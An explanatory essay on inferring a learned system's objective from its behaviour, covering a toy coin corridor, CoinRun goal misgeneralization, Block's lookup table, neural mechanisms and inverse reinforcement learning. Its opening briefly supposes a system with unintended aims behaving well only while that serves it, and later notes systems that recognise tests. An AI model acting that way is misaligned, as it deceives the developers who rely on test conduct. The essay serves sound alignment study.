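# Inferring a learned system's objective from its behaviour

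## What a behavioural record is, and three meanings of "objective"

Inferring a learned system's objective from its behaviour means working out what the system is trying to achieve from what it does. A learned system is a program produced by training, in which an algorithm adjusts a great many numbers until the program scores well on some task. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. The engineers know what they rewarded, but that doesn't tell them what the finished program pursues, if it pursues anything. The best evidence an observer could gather from outside is a list of the system's output for every input. Would that list be enough to work out what the system is trying to do? Real observers have only a small part of it, so they also need to know how much less they can infer from that part than from the whole list.

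Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long explained choices by ascribing goals, and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to compute a goal from recorded actions. But there is no established method for attributing goals to artificial agents, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Correctly identifying a system's goal helps to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether its good conduct in tests will continue, since a system with unintended aims may behave well only while doing so serves them. Anyone who attributes a goal to a dog or a chatbot also needs some idea of what would make the attribution true.

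### A coin in a corridor

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent stands in one cell and a coin lies in another. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. The round ends when it reaches the coin. The agent's input is its own position and the coin's, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible inputs. During training the coin always lies in cell 5, so only four inputs occur, with the agent in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4. The trained agent goes right on all four. It may have learned to seek the coin, or just to go right.

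The corridor is a miniature of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right through a level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching a coin, which they always placed against the wall at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), gives a sense of how little the coin mattered. An agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that only moved right, jumping and ducking at random, did so in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path.

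### Records, policies and rewards

A behavioural record is a list of inputs, each with the system's output. It is complete if it covers every input in a stated set, called the input space. A complete record for the corridor has 20 rows. It has no row for an empty corridor, or for one with two coins or six cells. An observer who cares about those cases must state a larger input space and fill in more rows.

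The rows of a behavioural record hold actions, not results. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Because the discounts are the same, we need a record of what each negotiator said to tell them apart. The percentage of coins collected, like the size of a discount, measures only the result.

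Cherep and colleagues also distinguish static systems, such as spam filters, which only turn each input into an output, from agents, whose actions change what they encounter next. This affects how an observer can fill in the rows. If an agent that always goes right starts in cell 1 with the coin in cell 5, it will never reveal what it does with the coin behind it unless someone puts it in that position.

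Many systems can give different outputs for the same input. For these the record pairs each input with a distribution over outputs, such as "right with probability 0.9, left with probability 0.1", which observers usually have to estimate by repetition. Arghal and colleagues did this for GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that they asked to walk through grid mazes one step at a time. They ran it ten times on each maze and counted how often it chose each action. The probabilities that the model computes for its next word would have hidden its uncertainty, because they go to 1 once it has finished reasoning. Counts are only estimates, so even the rows that an observer has tested stay approximate. For example, if the corridor agent went left a quarter of the time, it would still have a chance of 0.75 to the tenth power, about 6%, of going right on ten trials out of ten.

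Memory also enlarges the record, because the output of a system with memory depends on everything it has received so far, and each row therefore needs a whole input history. If an experimenter can move the agent and the coin between steps, the corridor offers 20 histories of length one, 400 of length two, 8,000 of length three and about ten trillion of length ten. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on what agent-like behaviour implies about internal structure, makes the general point that a table of behaviour needs a row for every observation sequence and so grows exponentially with time. The number of possible systems grows even faster. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) considered a simple moving object on a grid that reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and to its own last move (four). That makes 24 situations with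 four possible actions in each, so there are 4^24, or roughly 10^14, deterministic ways to behave.

A complete record describes a policy, which is a mapping from situations or histories to actions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the term for a rule, possibly random, that picks the next action from the history so far. A reward function is a numerical score for states, actions or transitions that an observer models the agent as maximising over time. Suppose reaching the coin earns 1, everything else earns 0, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the agent is in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 4, going right twice collects the reward on the second step, for a value of 0.9. Going left first delays the reward to the fourth step, for a value of 0.9^3 = 0.729, so right is the better action. Repeating this calculation for all 20 inputs gives the policy "seek the coin".

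That calculation derives a policy from a reward function. An observer with a record has to work backwards from the recorded behaviour to the reward function, and many other reward functions would have led to the same policy.

### Mapping, algorithm and purpose

A mathematician, a programmer and a biologist would give different kinds of answer if asked for a system's function. For the mathematician, a function is a set of ordered pairs, each an input and its output, and a complete record of a deterministic system is such a set. The programmer is more likely to describe the steps that produce the outputs. *Behavior versus structure*, a short web page on agent foundations research, gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return identical lists but use different steps to sort them. Infinitely many algorithms compute any given computable function. In the corridor, one program might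 compare the agent's cell number with the coin's, while another looks up the answer in a table of 20 entries.

In biology, an objective is a purpose, or function. Pumping blood is the heart's function, but supporting spectacles is only a useful effect of the nose. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) surveys their accounts. On Larry Wright's analysis, the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Later accounts replace Wright's "because" with a history of natural selection. Robert Cummins instead defined a part's function by what it contributes to the capacities of the whole, whatever its history. The two approaches disagree about a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life. An account based on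 selection can call it a malfunctioning heart, whereas for Cummins it lacks the function. Under either approach, a list of inputs and outputs is not enough to identify a purpose, because the observer also needs to know the thing's history for Wright's account or its parts for Cummins's.

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed analysing any information-processing system at three levels: what the system computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and which hardware carries them out (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Knowing what a system achieves usually doesn't tell us how it does so. But the top level also combines two of the meanings of "function", the mapping and the purpose. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr wanted to explain why a system needs to compute a given function, and that this requires looking beyond the mechanism to its environment and tasks.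 By the same reasoning, a complete behavioural record shows what the system computes, but somebody still has to supply the reason.

### As-if, represented and selected objectives

The word "objective" can mean three things. An as-if objective is one that would produce the observed behaviour if the system pursued it, whatever actually happens inside the system. A represented objective is encoded inside the system, which uses it to choose actions. The selected function is the effect for which evolution, training or design kept the system or one of its parts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions, using the terms behavioural objective, mesa-objective and base objective. One of its examples is a bottle cap, which has a selected function because people designed it to keep water in the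 bottle, but runs no process that pursues a goal.

As-if objectives can be very informative. Orseau and colleagues cite AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game go at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. As-if objectives can also be empty. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any object can be credited with the objective of doing whatever it does, so a bottle cap would succeed perfectly at behaving like a bottle cap. An as-if objective is useful only when it is more compact than the record or predicts behaviour beyond it.

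The difficulty with represented objectives is deciding how explicit the representation has to be. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches among options for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a looser test, in which the system must consistently choose its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the system favours. A neural network might do this implicitly, with outcomes and plans spread through its weights. A network that passes only the looser test could have the same behavioural record as one that passes both.

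A system's selected function can differ from the objective it represents. Evolution favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet some people decide not to have children. CoinRun may be a similar case. Training rewarded agents only for getting the coin, but results in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggest that one such agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, "get the coin" correctly describes what training selected for and works as an as-if objective on the training levels, but it does not describe anything inside the agent.

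The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats ascribing beliefs and desires as a strategy for predicting behaviour. Someone who takes that view to its end will say that having a goal just means having an as-if objective that predicts behaviour successfully. We can't assume, then, that the represented objective is the real one and the others are substitutes.

### From four inputs to twenty, and from twenty to an objective

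An observer who watches the corridor agent in training and concludes that it seeks the coin has made two inferences. The first is from the agent's behaviour on the four tested inputs to its behaviour on all 20, and the second is from its behaviour on all 20 to an objective. These inferences fail for different reasons, and correcting them requires different evidence.

The table compares "seek the coin" with "go right" on every input.

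| | Coin in 1 | Coin in 2 | Coin in 3 | Coin in 4 | Coin in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in 1 | – | agree | agree | agree | agree (seen in training) |
| Agent in 2 | differ | – | agree | agree | agree (seen in training) |
| Agent in 3 | differ | differ | – | agree | agree (seen in training) |
| Agent in 4 | differ | differ | differ | – | agree (seen in training) |
| Agent in 5 | differ | differ | differ | differ | – |

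The two candidates agree on the 10 inputs where the coin lies to the right and differ on the 10 where it lies to the left. With two actions and 20 inputs, there are 2^20 deterministic policies, a little over a million. The training observations fix the action for four inputs and leave 16 free, so 2^16 = 65,536 policies remain, including these two. Most of them have no simple description. If an observer tests the six other inputs with the coin on the right and the agent goes right each time, the observer has covered half of the input space but still cannot tell "seek the coin" from "go right". A single trial with the agent in cell 4 and the coin in cell 3 would distinguish them.

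How much that trial settles depends on the hypothesis class, the set of possibilities the observer is willing to consider. If the class contains only the two candidates, the trial determines all 20 rows. If it contains every deterministic policy, 2^15 = 32,768 policies still fit the trial and the training observations. Any inference from tested to untested inputs relies on some such restriction of the class, and the inference is riskier when the system can recognise a test.

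Developers can also change the training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and finds that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level can handle coins placed anywhere. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly helped. These findings are about which policy training produces, and do not show an observer which policy an agent already has.

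Now suppose that the observer has filled in all 20 rows and found "right" in every one. There is nothing left to predict within this input space, and "seek the coin" is ruled out as an account of what a competent agent is doing. But "go right", "stay in cell 5" and "press against the right-hand wall" all call for the same action on every row. Langosco and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since their agents might have been heading for a tall wall rather than simply moving right, as they acknowledged. They could run further experiments, which favoured moving right. No such experiment is possible in the corridor, because its right-hand wall is always in the same place, and more trials on the same 20 inputs would only repeat the record. To tell the three descriptions apart, somebody would have to enlarge the input space, look inside the agent or find out how it came about. If the agent turned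 out to be just a table with "right" in every row, there might be no represented objective to find.

Beliefs make it even harder to infer a goal from behaviour. The same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, and Levine notes that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. People can infer what an animal believes because they can more or less take its goal for granted. A dog near unattended food probably wants to eat it, so what the dog does is evidence of what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this approach doesn't carry over to language models, because observers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

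## Same outputs, different mechanisms

A complete record of a system's behaviour shows which output follows each input, but it doesn't determine the mechanism that produces those outputs. Bubblesort and quicksort, for example, return the same sorted list for any list of numbers but use different steps. A represented objective is part of the mechanism, so an observer can't identify it from the behavioural record alone.

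Bubblesort and quicksort both put the list 2, 4, 3, 1 in order, but they use different steps. Bubblesort goes through the list from left to right, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and then repeats the pass without the last item, which is now in its place. The first pass gives 2, 3, 1, 4, and two more passes finish the sort, after six comparisons in all. Quicksort picks an item, such as the first, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then treats each part in the same way. Comparing 2 with the other three items gives 1, 2, 4, 3, and a fourth comparison, between 4 and 3, finishes the sort. The two programs return the same sorted list for each of the 24 possible orders of four different numbers.

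Someone who stopped bubblesort and quicksort after three comparisons would see two different partly sorted lists. On long lists, running time alone would distinguish them, because bubblesort needs 499,500 comparisons to sort a thousand items and quicksort needs about 11,000 on average. But a record of final outputs contains neither the partly sorted lists nor the running times. If the observer added running times, a programmer could slow quicksort down until its times matched bubblesort's.

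### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), asked whether intelligence could be purely a matter of behaviour. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, and a 200-line program had already done it by imitating a psychiatrist, mostly by spotting keywords such as "father" and printing a stock reply. To remove the need for a judge, Block defined intelligence on the behaviourist's behalf, at least in conversation, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition makes intelligence a property of the complete behavioural record, including replies to remarks that nobody will ever make.

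Block chose the word "capacity" so that a paralysed person, or a clever person who acts stupid, would still count as intelligent. His machine is meant to be a counterexample to the intuition that anything able to imitate intelligence perfectly must be intelligent.

Block's first premise is that a conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, because a person can type only so much in an hour and a keyboard has only so many keys. He argued that this also holds for sight and hearing, which seem to vary continuously, because rounding every stimulus finely enough would not change behaviour. Even if it did, a Martian whose eyes sent its brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures could still be intelligent, and only finitely many such series are possible in an hour.

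One could object that a proper test has no fixed length. Block replied that people die, so no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A more careful objector would say that our language abilities could continue indefinitely if we had unlimited memory and never got bored, while a table must run out. Block accepted this but pointed out that the objection now relies on memory, motivation and language mechanisms, which a behaviourist definition was supposed to avoid.

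Next, Block supposed that a large team of programmers writes down every one-hour conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores them all. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence. A tidier version stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. Neither version could discuss this morning's news, but an intelligent person cut off from the news couldn't either.

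Block then claimed that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block argued that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by cosmic accident, because all it does is search a list. He therefore didn't attribute its lack of intelligence to its borrowing from the programmers.

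Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He excluded only one sort of process, and was happy to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked differently from ours. A committed behaviourist can still reject his judgement that the lookup table is no more intelligent than a toaster. Block himself mentioned philosophers who would ascribe a mind to a human-like robot that a crowd of tiny people operates from inside, and they could say the same of the table. His paper has no further argument that would force them to change their minds, since it offers no positive account of intelligent processing.

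Regardless of that judgement, the table has no represented objective, because it holds only conversations. Whether it could have a goal in some other sense depends on what a goal is. If a person and a table had the same complete record, we could not tell from that record whether a represented objective had produced it.

### Could such a table exist?

Block's table would be enormous. He cited an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. That allows 10^1500 hour-long conversations of 100 sentences. The tree branches only at the interrogator's 50 sentences, but it still ends in 10^750 branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles. If each particle could store one branch, there would be enough for five of the interrogator's remarks but not six.

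That count ignores the time signals would take to cross so large a memory. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, treated the objection as a physics problem. He used the age of the universe to calculate the longest test that a memorising machine could pass, then lowered that limit to account for communication time. His blog summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), gives the result as no more than a few seconds.

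Block had already answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable exception refutes it. This is a good answer to anyone who says that "intelligent" simply means "able to reply sensibly", but it has less force against someone who uses conversation as evidence about actual machines. In our universe, nothing can use Block's table to keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, whatever the interrogator says. Shieber argued along these lines that a Turing test can reveal the extra conditions that critics place on intelligence.

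Ruling out the full table still leaves many other mechanisms. Block suggested combining a smaller table with tricks like those of the psychiatrist program. The combination would only have to do as well as an ordinary, easily bored human. He also imagined a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movements of all the particles in the person's body. This machine could run for a decade on the same equations, so it would not need a table that grows with the conversation. Block thought it was arguably unintelligent too, but admitted he hadn't made the full case.

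Some AI researchers might prefer to amend the definition so that intelligence means replying sensibly without exponential growth in the resources required. Block replied that this gives up pure behaviourism, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. Any argument from size also gives up pure behaviourism, because the observer has to know how big the system is, or at least how big it could be, and the list of inputs and outputs doesn't include that.

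### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

Even if Block's table is not intelligent, the people who filled it in were. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, similarly conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention. He used "agent-like architecture" to mean, roughly, a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

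A giant table doesn't immediately refute the conjecture, because perhaps only an agent could have produced it. Neither does a program that prints every possible table, since someone would still have to pick out the right one. But the right table could also arise by luck. If each of the 20 entries in the corridor agent's table is a random choice between two equally likely options, the agent has a 1 in 2^20 chance, about one in a million, of always heading for the coin. Such accidents are far rarer with larger input spaces, and a probabilistic version of the conjecture, which Garrabrant also suggested, could allow for them.

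If the conjecture is true, agent-like behaviour implies that there is or was an agent somewhere. But that agent may be a programmer who wanted to win a bet, or the closest thing to a search may be natural selection. The system itself need not represent the objective of that agent or process.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes running every policy in one class in every environment in another, discarding the policies that perform poorly, and asking what structure the rest must have. The environments have to be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out, with no model of the maze and no goal. Lookup tables also pass the filter, unless the researcher limits the length of the policies or adds environments for which the tables have no rows. Ideally, a theorem would give the least agent-like structure a policy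 could have, given its length, running time and performance. The essay describes the idea as less than a conjecture so far, because most of its terms still need definitions.

Alfred Harwood, who worked on that project, made the point about length precise in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. A program that computes a function has a fixed length no matter how many inputs are tested, but a lookup table needs another entry for each one. An observer who knows the length of the program in a black box can therefore rule out a lookup table once the program has given more correct answers than a table of that length could hold.

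To find that point, Harwood worked out the smallest possible table. With D tested inputs, the table has 2D cells, half for the inputs and half for the outputs. The program can save space by storing a short code in each cell, with the shortest codes for the most common strings. The best such code uses log2(2D/n) bits per cell for a string that fills n cells. If every string occurs only once, the table needs 2D × log2(2D) bits. For 502 inputs, this is 1,004 × 9.97, or slightly over 10,000 bits. A program of 10,000 bits that answers all 502 correctly can't be a table. In practice, the observer could stop testing sooner, because the formula leaves out the parts of the program that encode, search and decode.

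The limit is much less useful when outputs repeat. In the corridor, each of the 20 inputs occurs once, while "left" and "right" occur ten times each. The formula gives about 146 bits, the equivalent of 18 typed characters. A line of code that compares the two cell numbers is about as long, so an observer couldn't tell from length alone whether the table or the code was running. A list of the 20 outputs in a fixed order would take only 20 bits, but it isn't a table under Harwood's definition, which requires a representation of every input.

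The limit is more restrictive for large language models. A network with 20 billion 16-bit weights holds 3.2 × 10^11 bits. If its vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^20 possible four-token inputs, so it can't store a table with a row for each.

But ruling out a lookup table still leaves many possible mechanisms. A limit on program length that excludes a table of sorted lists will admit both bubblesort and quicksort, since both are short. The program may also compute a different function that happens to agree on the tested inputs, or it may combine calculation with a table. One example, from an exchange below Harwood's essay, is a program that calculates the last digit of a number and then looks up that digit's square in a table with ten rows. Harwood would say that this program really computes its function, since its length stays fixed however many numbers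 it handles. One commenter replied that almost all real programs are mixtures of this kind, and that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it is a table.

### One picture, two networks

Trained neural networks can be mixtures too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. It keeps track of the board with many narrow rules, one of which applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already pieces on B4 and C4. Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that performs perfectly must also be well organised inside, so they chose networks so small that anyone can see their whole behaviour at a glance.

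Each of these networks draws one image. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour. Each pixel is therefore one row of the behavioural record, and the image shows all the rows. The researchers could also draw each neuron's activity as a separate image.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the most interesting of 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and combined the networks that had generated the chosen images to make another 15. There was no target image, but one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing its calculation. They then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method,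 which adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error.

The two networks draw skulls that look identical, but they construct them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network builds its skull from a patchwork of irregular shapes. None of its twelve inner layers represents the two sides symmetrically, and symmetry appears only in the output.

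The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights made the mouth open wider and another made the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. Varying weights in the trained network distorted the picture and almost always spoiled its symmetry. They got similar results with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit, while weights in the trained one often altered the stem, the body and the colour together. This disorder might only have meant that they were looking at the wrong combinations of neurons, so they also tried other combinations and random directions of change. The trained network still looked disorganised. The published pictures are a selection, but the full set is publicly available.

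The two networks' outputs are "identical" only in a limited sense. The training reduced the average squared error over a grid of 256 × 256 pixels, so the colours match very closely at those 65,536 points. The outputs at those points are a complete record of behaviour only if the input space contains no others. The networks may differ between the points, and even at the points their colours may differ by too little to see.

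It is also unclear how much gradient descent was responsible. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm tried to reproduce particular Picbreeder images without visitors to guide it. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the optimisation method. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

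A network's internal mechanism doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the colour of a pixel, but it does matter when someone alters the network or trains it on something new. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) states one such effect in its title. Networks organised like the evolved skull are apparently less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. Two systems that have behaved identically so far may therefore behave differently after the same further training.

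A system's mistakes may also reveal a disorganised mechanism. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it got the total right three times out of three. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong three times out of three. They took this as evidence that the model used different procedures for adding different things. GPT-4, its successor, gets such sums right, so we can't tell from its answers whether it has one procedure for addition or several separate ones that all work.

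The skull networks have no objectives, but the method of changing one part and watching the output would also apply to systems that may have them. Suppose one corridor program stores a target, currently set to the coin's cell, and always moves towards it. Another looks up the same 20 actions in a table, so the two behave identically on every input. If someone resets the first program's target to cell 1, it will head there wherever the coin is, whereas changing one entry in the second program's table changes its action for only one input.

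### Changing the inside without changing the output

Picbreeder provides a few striking examples, but in simpler networks researchers can work out the full range of alternatives. Braun, Grant and Saxe did this for linear networks with two layers of weights in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025). Such a network multiplies its inputs by the first set of weights to get the values of its hidden neurons, then multiplies those values by the second set to get its outputs.

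The smallest network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. To multiply its input by 6, it can use weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. For an input of 1, the hidden value is 2 with the first pair and 1 with the second, but the output is 6 both times. A larger network of this kind has two weight matrices, W1 and W2, and its output for an input x is W2W1x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The hidden values change from W1x to QW1x, so they can be rotated, stretched or mixed together.

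Braun and colleagues found that this freedom, along with freedom in how the network handles irrelevant inputs, allows almost any arrangement of the hidden values. In one example, they trained a network to place items in a hierarchy, as biologists do with animals. They then chose weights that kept every output correct but arranged the items' hidden values in the shape of an elephant. An observer who expected related items to have similar hidden values would have found a clear pattern unrelated to the task.

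Some extra assumptions narrow the possibilities. Suppose that small random errors of equal size affect both weights in the smallest network. For an input of 1, the expected squared error in the output then rises with the sum of the squares of the two weights. That sum is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, and 13 for 2 and 3. Its minimum is 12, when both weights are √6. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that, in the networks that best withstand errors in their weights, the training data determine which items have similar hidden values, and only rotations and reflections of the whole arrangement remain free. Neither resistance to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data narrows the possibilities in this way.

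Networks with nonlinear neurons are too complicated for a full analysis, but they have a similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden values for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before, though its exact outputs and its choices on other images may have changed. They also rearranged the hidden values by methods that preserve the exact output for every possible input, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

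### When queries reveal the weights

An observer who knows enough about how a network is built can sometimes recover its weights from its outputs alone. The best-known results concern networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, passes the total on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. As the network's input varies, each unit switches on or off at some point, and the network's output usually changes slope there.

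Suppose an observer knows that a network has one input and a single hidden layer of two ReLUs, and finds that its output is 0 up to x = 1, then rises with a slope of 2 until x = 4 and a slope of 5 after that. One unit must switch on at 1 and add 2 to the slope, and the other must switch on at 4 and add 3. Neither can be on to the left of 1, because the output is flat there and their contributions could not cancel. So the network computes 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + 3 × ReLU(x − 4). The observer can't tell which unit comes first in the layer, or whether one has incoming weights ten times as large and an outgoing weight ten times smaller, but the behaviour determines everything else about the mechanism.

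David Rolnick and Konrad Kording extended the idea to deep networks in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020). With several inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. The boundary of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Kording used queries to locate the boundaries and follow them to the bends, and could often work out a unit's layer and weights this way. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020), Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert studied how much such a method could recover. For architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output, they constructed networks whose weights can be changed without altering the mapping only by reordering and rescaling.

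These results need conditions that rule out awkward cases. For example, if a unit has an outgoing weight of zero, no query can reveal its incoming weights. The observer must also be able to query the network between any two inputs, however close, and measure the outputs precisely. That is a reasonable idealisation for a network that takes numbers as input, but not for a chatbot, because a user can't type an input halfway between two words. Braun and colleagues list the general question of when behaviour determines a network's weights as an open problem.

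The theorems are consistent with the skull example, even though the trained and evolved networks have the same architecture. The theorems apply to networks that agree exactly over a continuous range of inputs. The skull networks agree closely on a grid of pixels, and most of their neurons use sine waves, bell curves and other functions instead of ReLUs. If their outputs differ slightly between the pixels, querying them there could distinguish them.

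The range of mechanisms that fit a complete record therefore depends on the hypothesis class. In the example with slopes of 2 and 5, only one network with two hidden ReLUs fits, apart from reordering and rescaling the units. If the class allows three ReLUs, networks that split one unit's contribution between two units, in any proportion, also fit. If it allows any program, a list of instructions such as "if x is less than 1, output 0" fits too, as do infinitely many other programs.

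A developer usually knows the architecture, but also has the weights and so doesn't need to recover them. An outsider may have to guess the architecture. If the outsider assumes the system is a network with two ReLUs when it is actually the list of instructions, the method will still return a set of weights. Those weights will reproduce the correct output for every input, so no further query could expose the mistake.

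## How many reward functions fit one optimal policy

An observer who can't recover a system's mechanism may settle for a reward function that accounts for its behaviour. Suppose the observer knows the agent's whole policy and how every action changes the agent's situation, and that the agent is rational, always choosing the action that leads to the most discounted reward in the long run. Infinitely many reward functions still fit the policy. Some differ only in their units, but others seem to describe quite different aims.

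### Working backwards from a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function that a given policy optimises. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could work out the cost function it minimises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

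The main obstacle they met was degeneracy. If a reward function gives the agent the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal, including the recorded one. In the corridor, this holds only if the reward is zero, because a round ends when the agent reaches the coin. With a reward of 1 per step, the agent would do best to avoid the coin and keep collecting reward. A penalty of 1 for each departure from the recorded actions, with no other reward, also fits any policy, but it only restates the behaviour it is meant to explain.

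Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions that fit a given policy. In every state, the recorded action must lead to at least as much reward as each alternative. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so the reward functions that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides, which always includes the zero reward. To choose one, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function that makes the recorded actions beat the next best ones by a wide margin while giving few states any reward. This rule avoids degenerate answers, but the recorded policy is just as optimal for the others in the region, so the choice reflects a preference for strong and simple explanations.

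### Potential shaping

Nobody would accept a fine for departing from the record as an account of what an agent wants. Other reward functions that fit the same policy look more like real aims. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, investigated which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy, and found a large family of them, now known as potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

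R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the corridor. The agent gives up the potential of the state it leaves and gains the discounted potential of the state it enters.

A path of two moves, from s0 to s1 and then to s2, shows why this is harmless. The first move adds γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0). The second adds γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1), discounted by γ because it comes a step later. The Φ(s1) terms cancel, leaving γ²Φ(s2) − Φ(s0). On a longer path, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way. If the path goes on forever, discounting shrinks the final term to zero. If it stops at the end of a round, the final term is zero because the definition requires a potential of zero there. Every path from s0 therefore loses exactly Φ(s0), so the best action doesn't change.

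Suppose that the coin is in cell 5, reaching it gives a reward of 1, and the agent is in cell 3. The coin is again two cells away, so going right is worth 0.9 and going left first is worth 0.729. Now suppose cell 3 has a potential of 5 and every other cell has a potential of 0. This subtracts 5 from the reward for leaving cell 3 and adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for entering it. Going right is now worth −5 + 0.9 = −4.1. If the agent goes left first, it loses 5 on leaving cell 3, gains 4.5 on returning, loses 5 on leaving again, and then gains 1 on reaching the coin. After discounting, these rewards sum to −5 + 4.05 − 4.05 + 0.729 = −4.271. Going right is still worth 0.171 more than going left first, the same difference as before the potentials were added.

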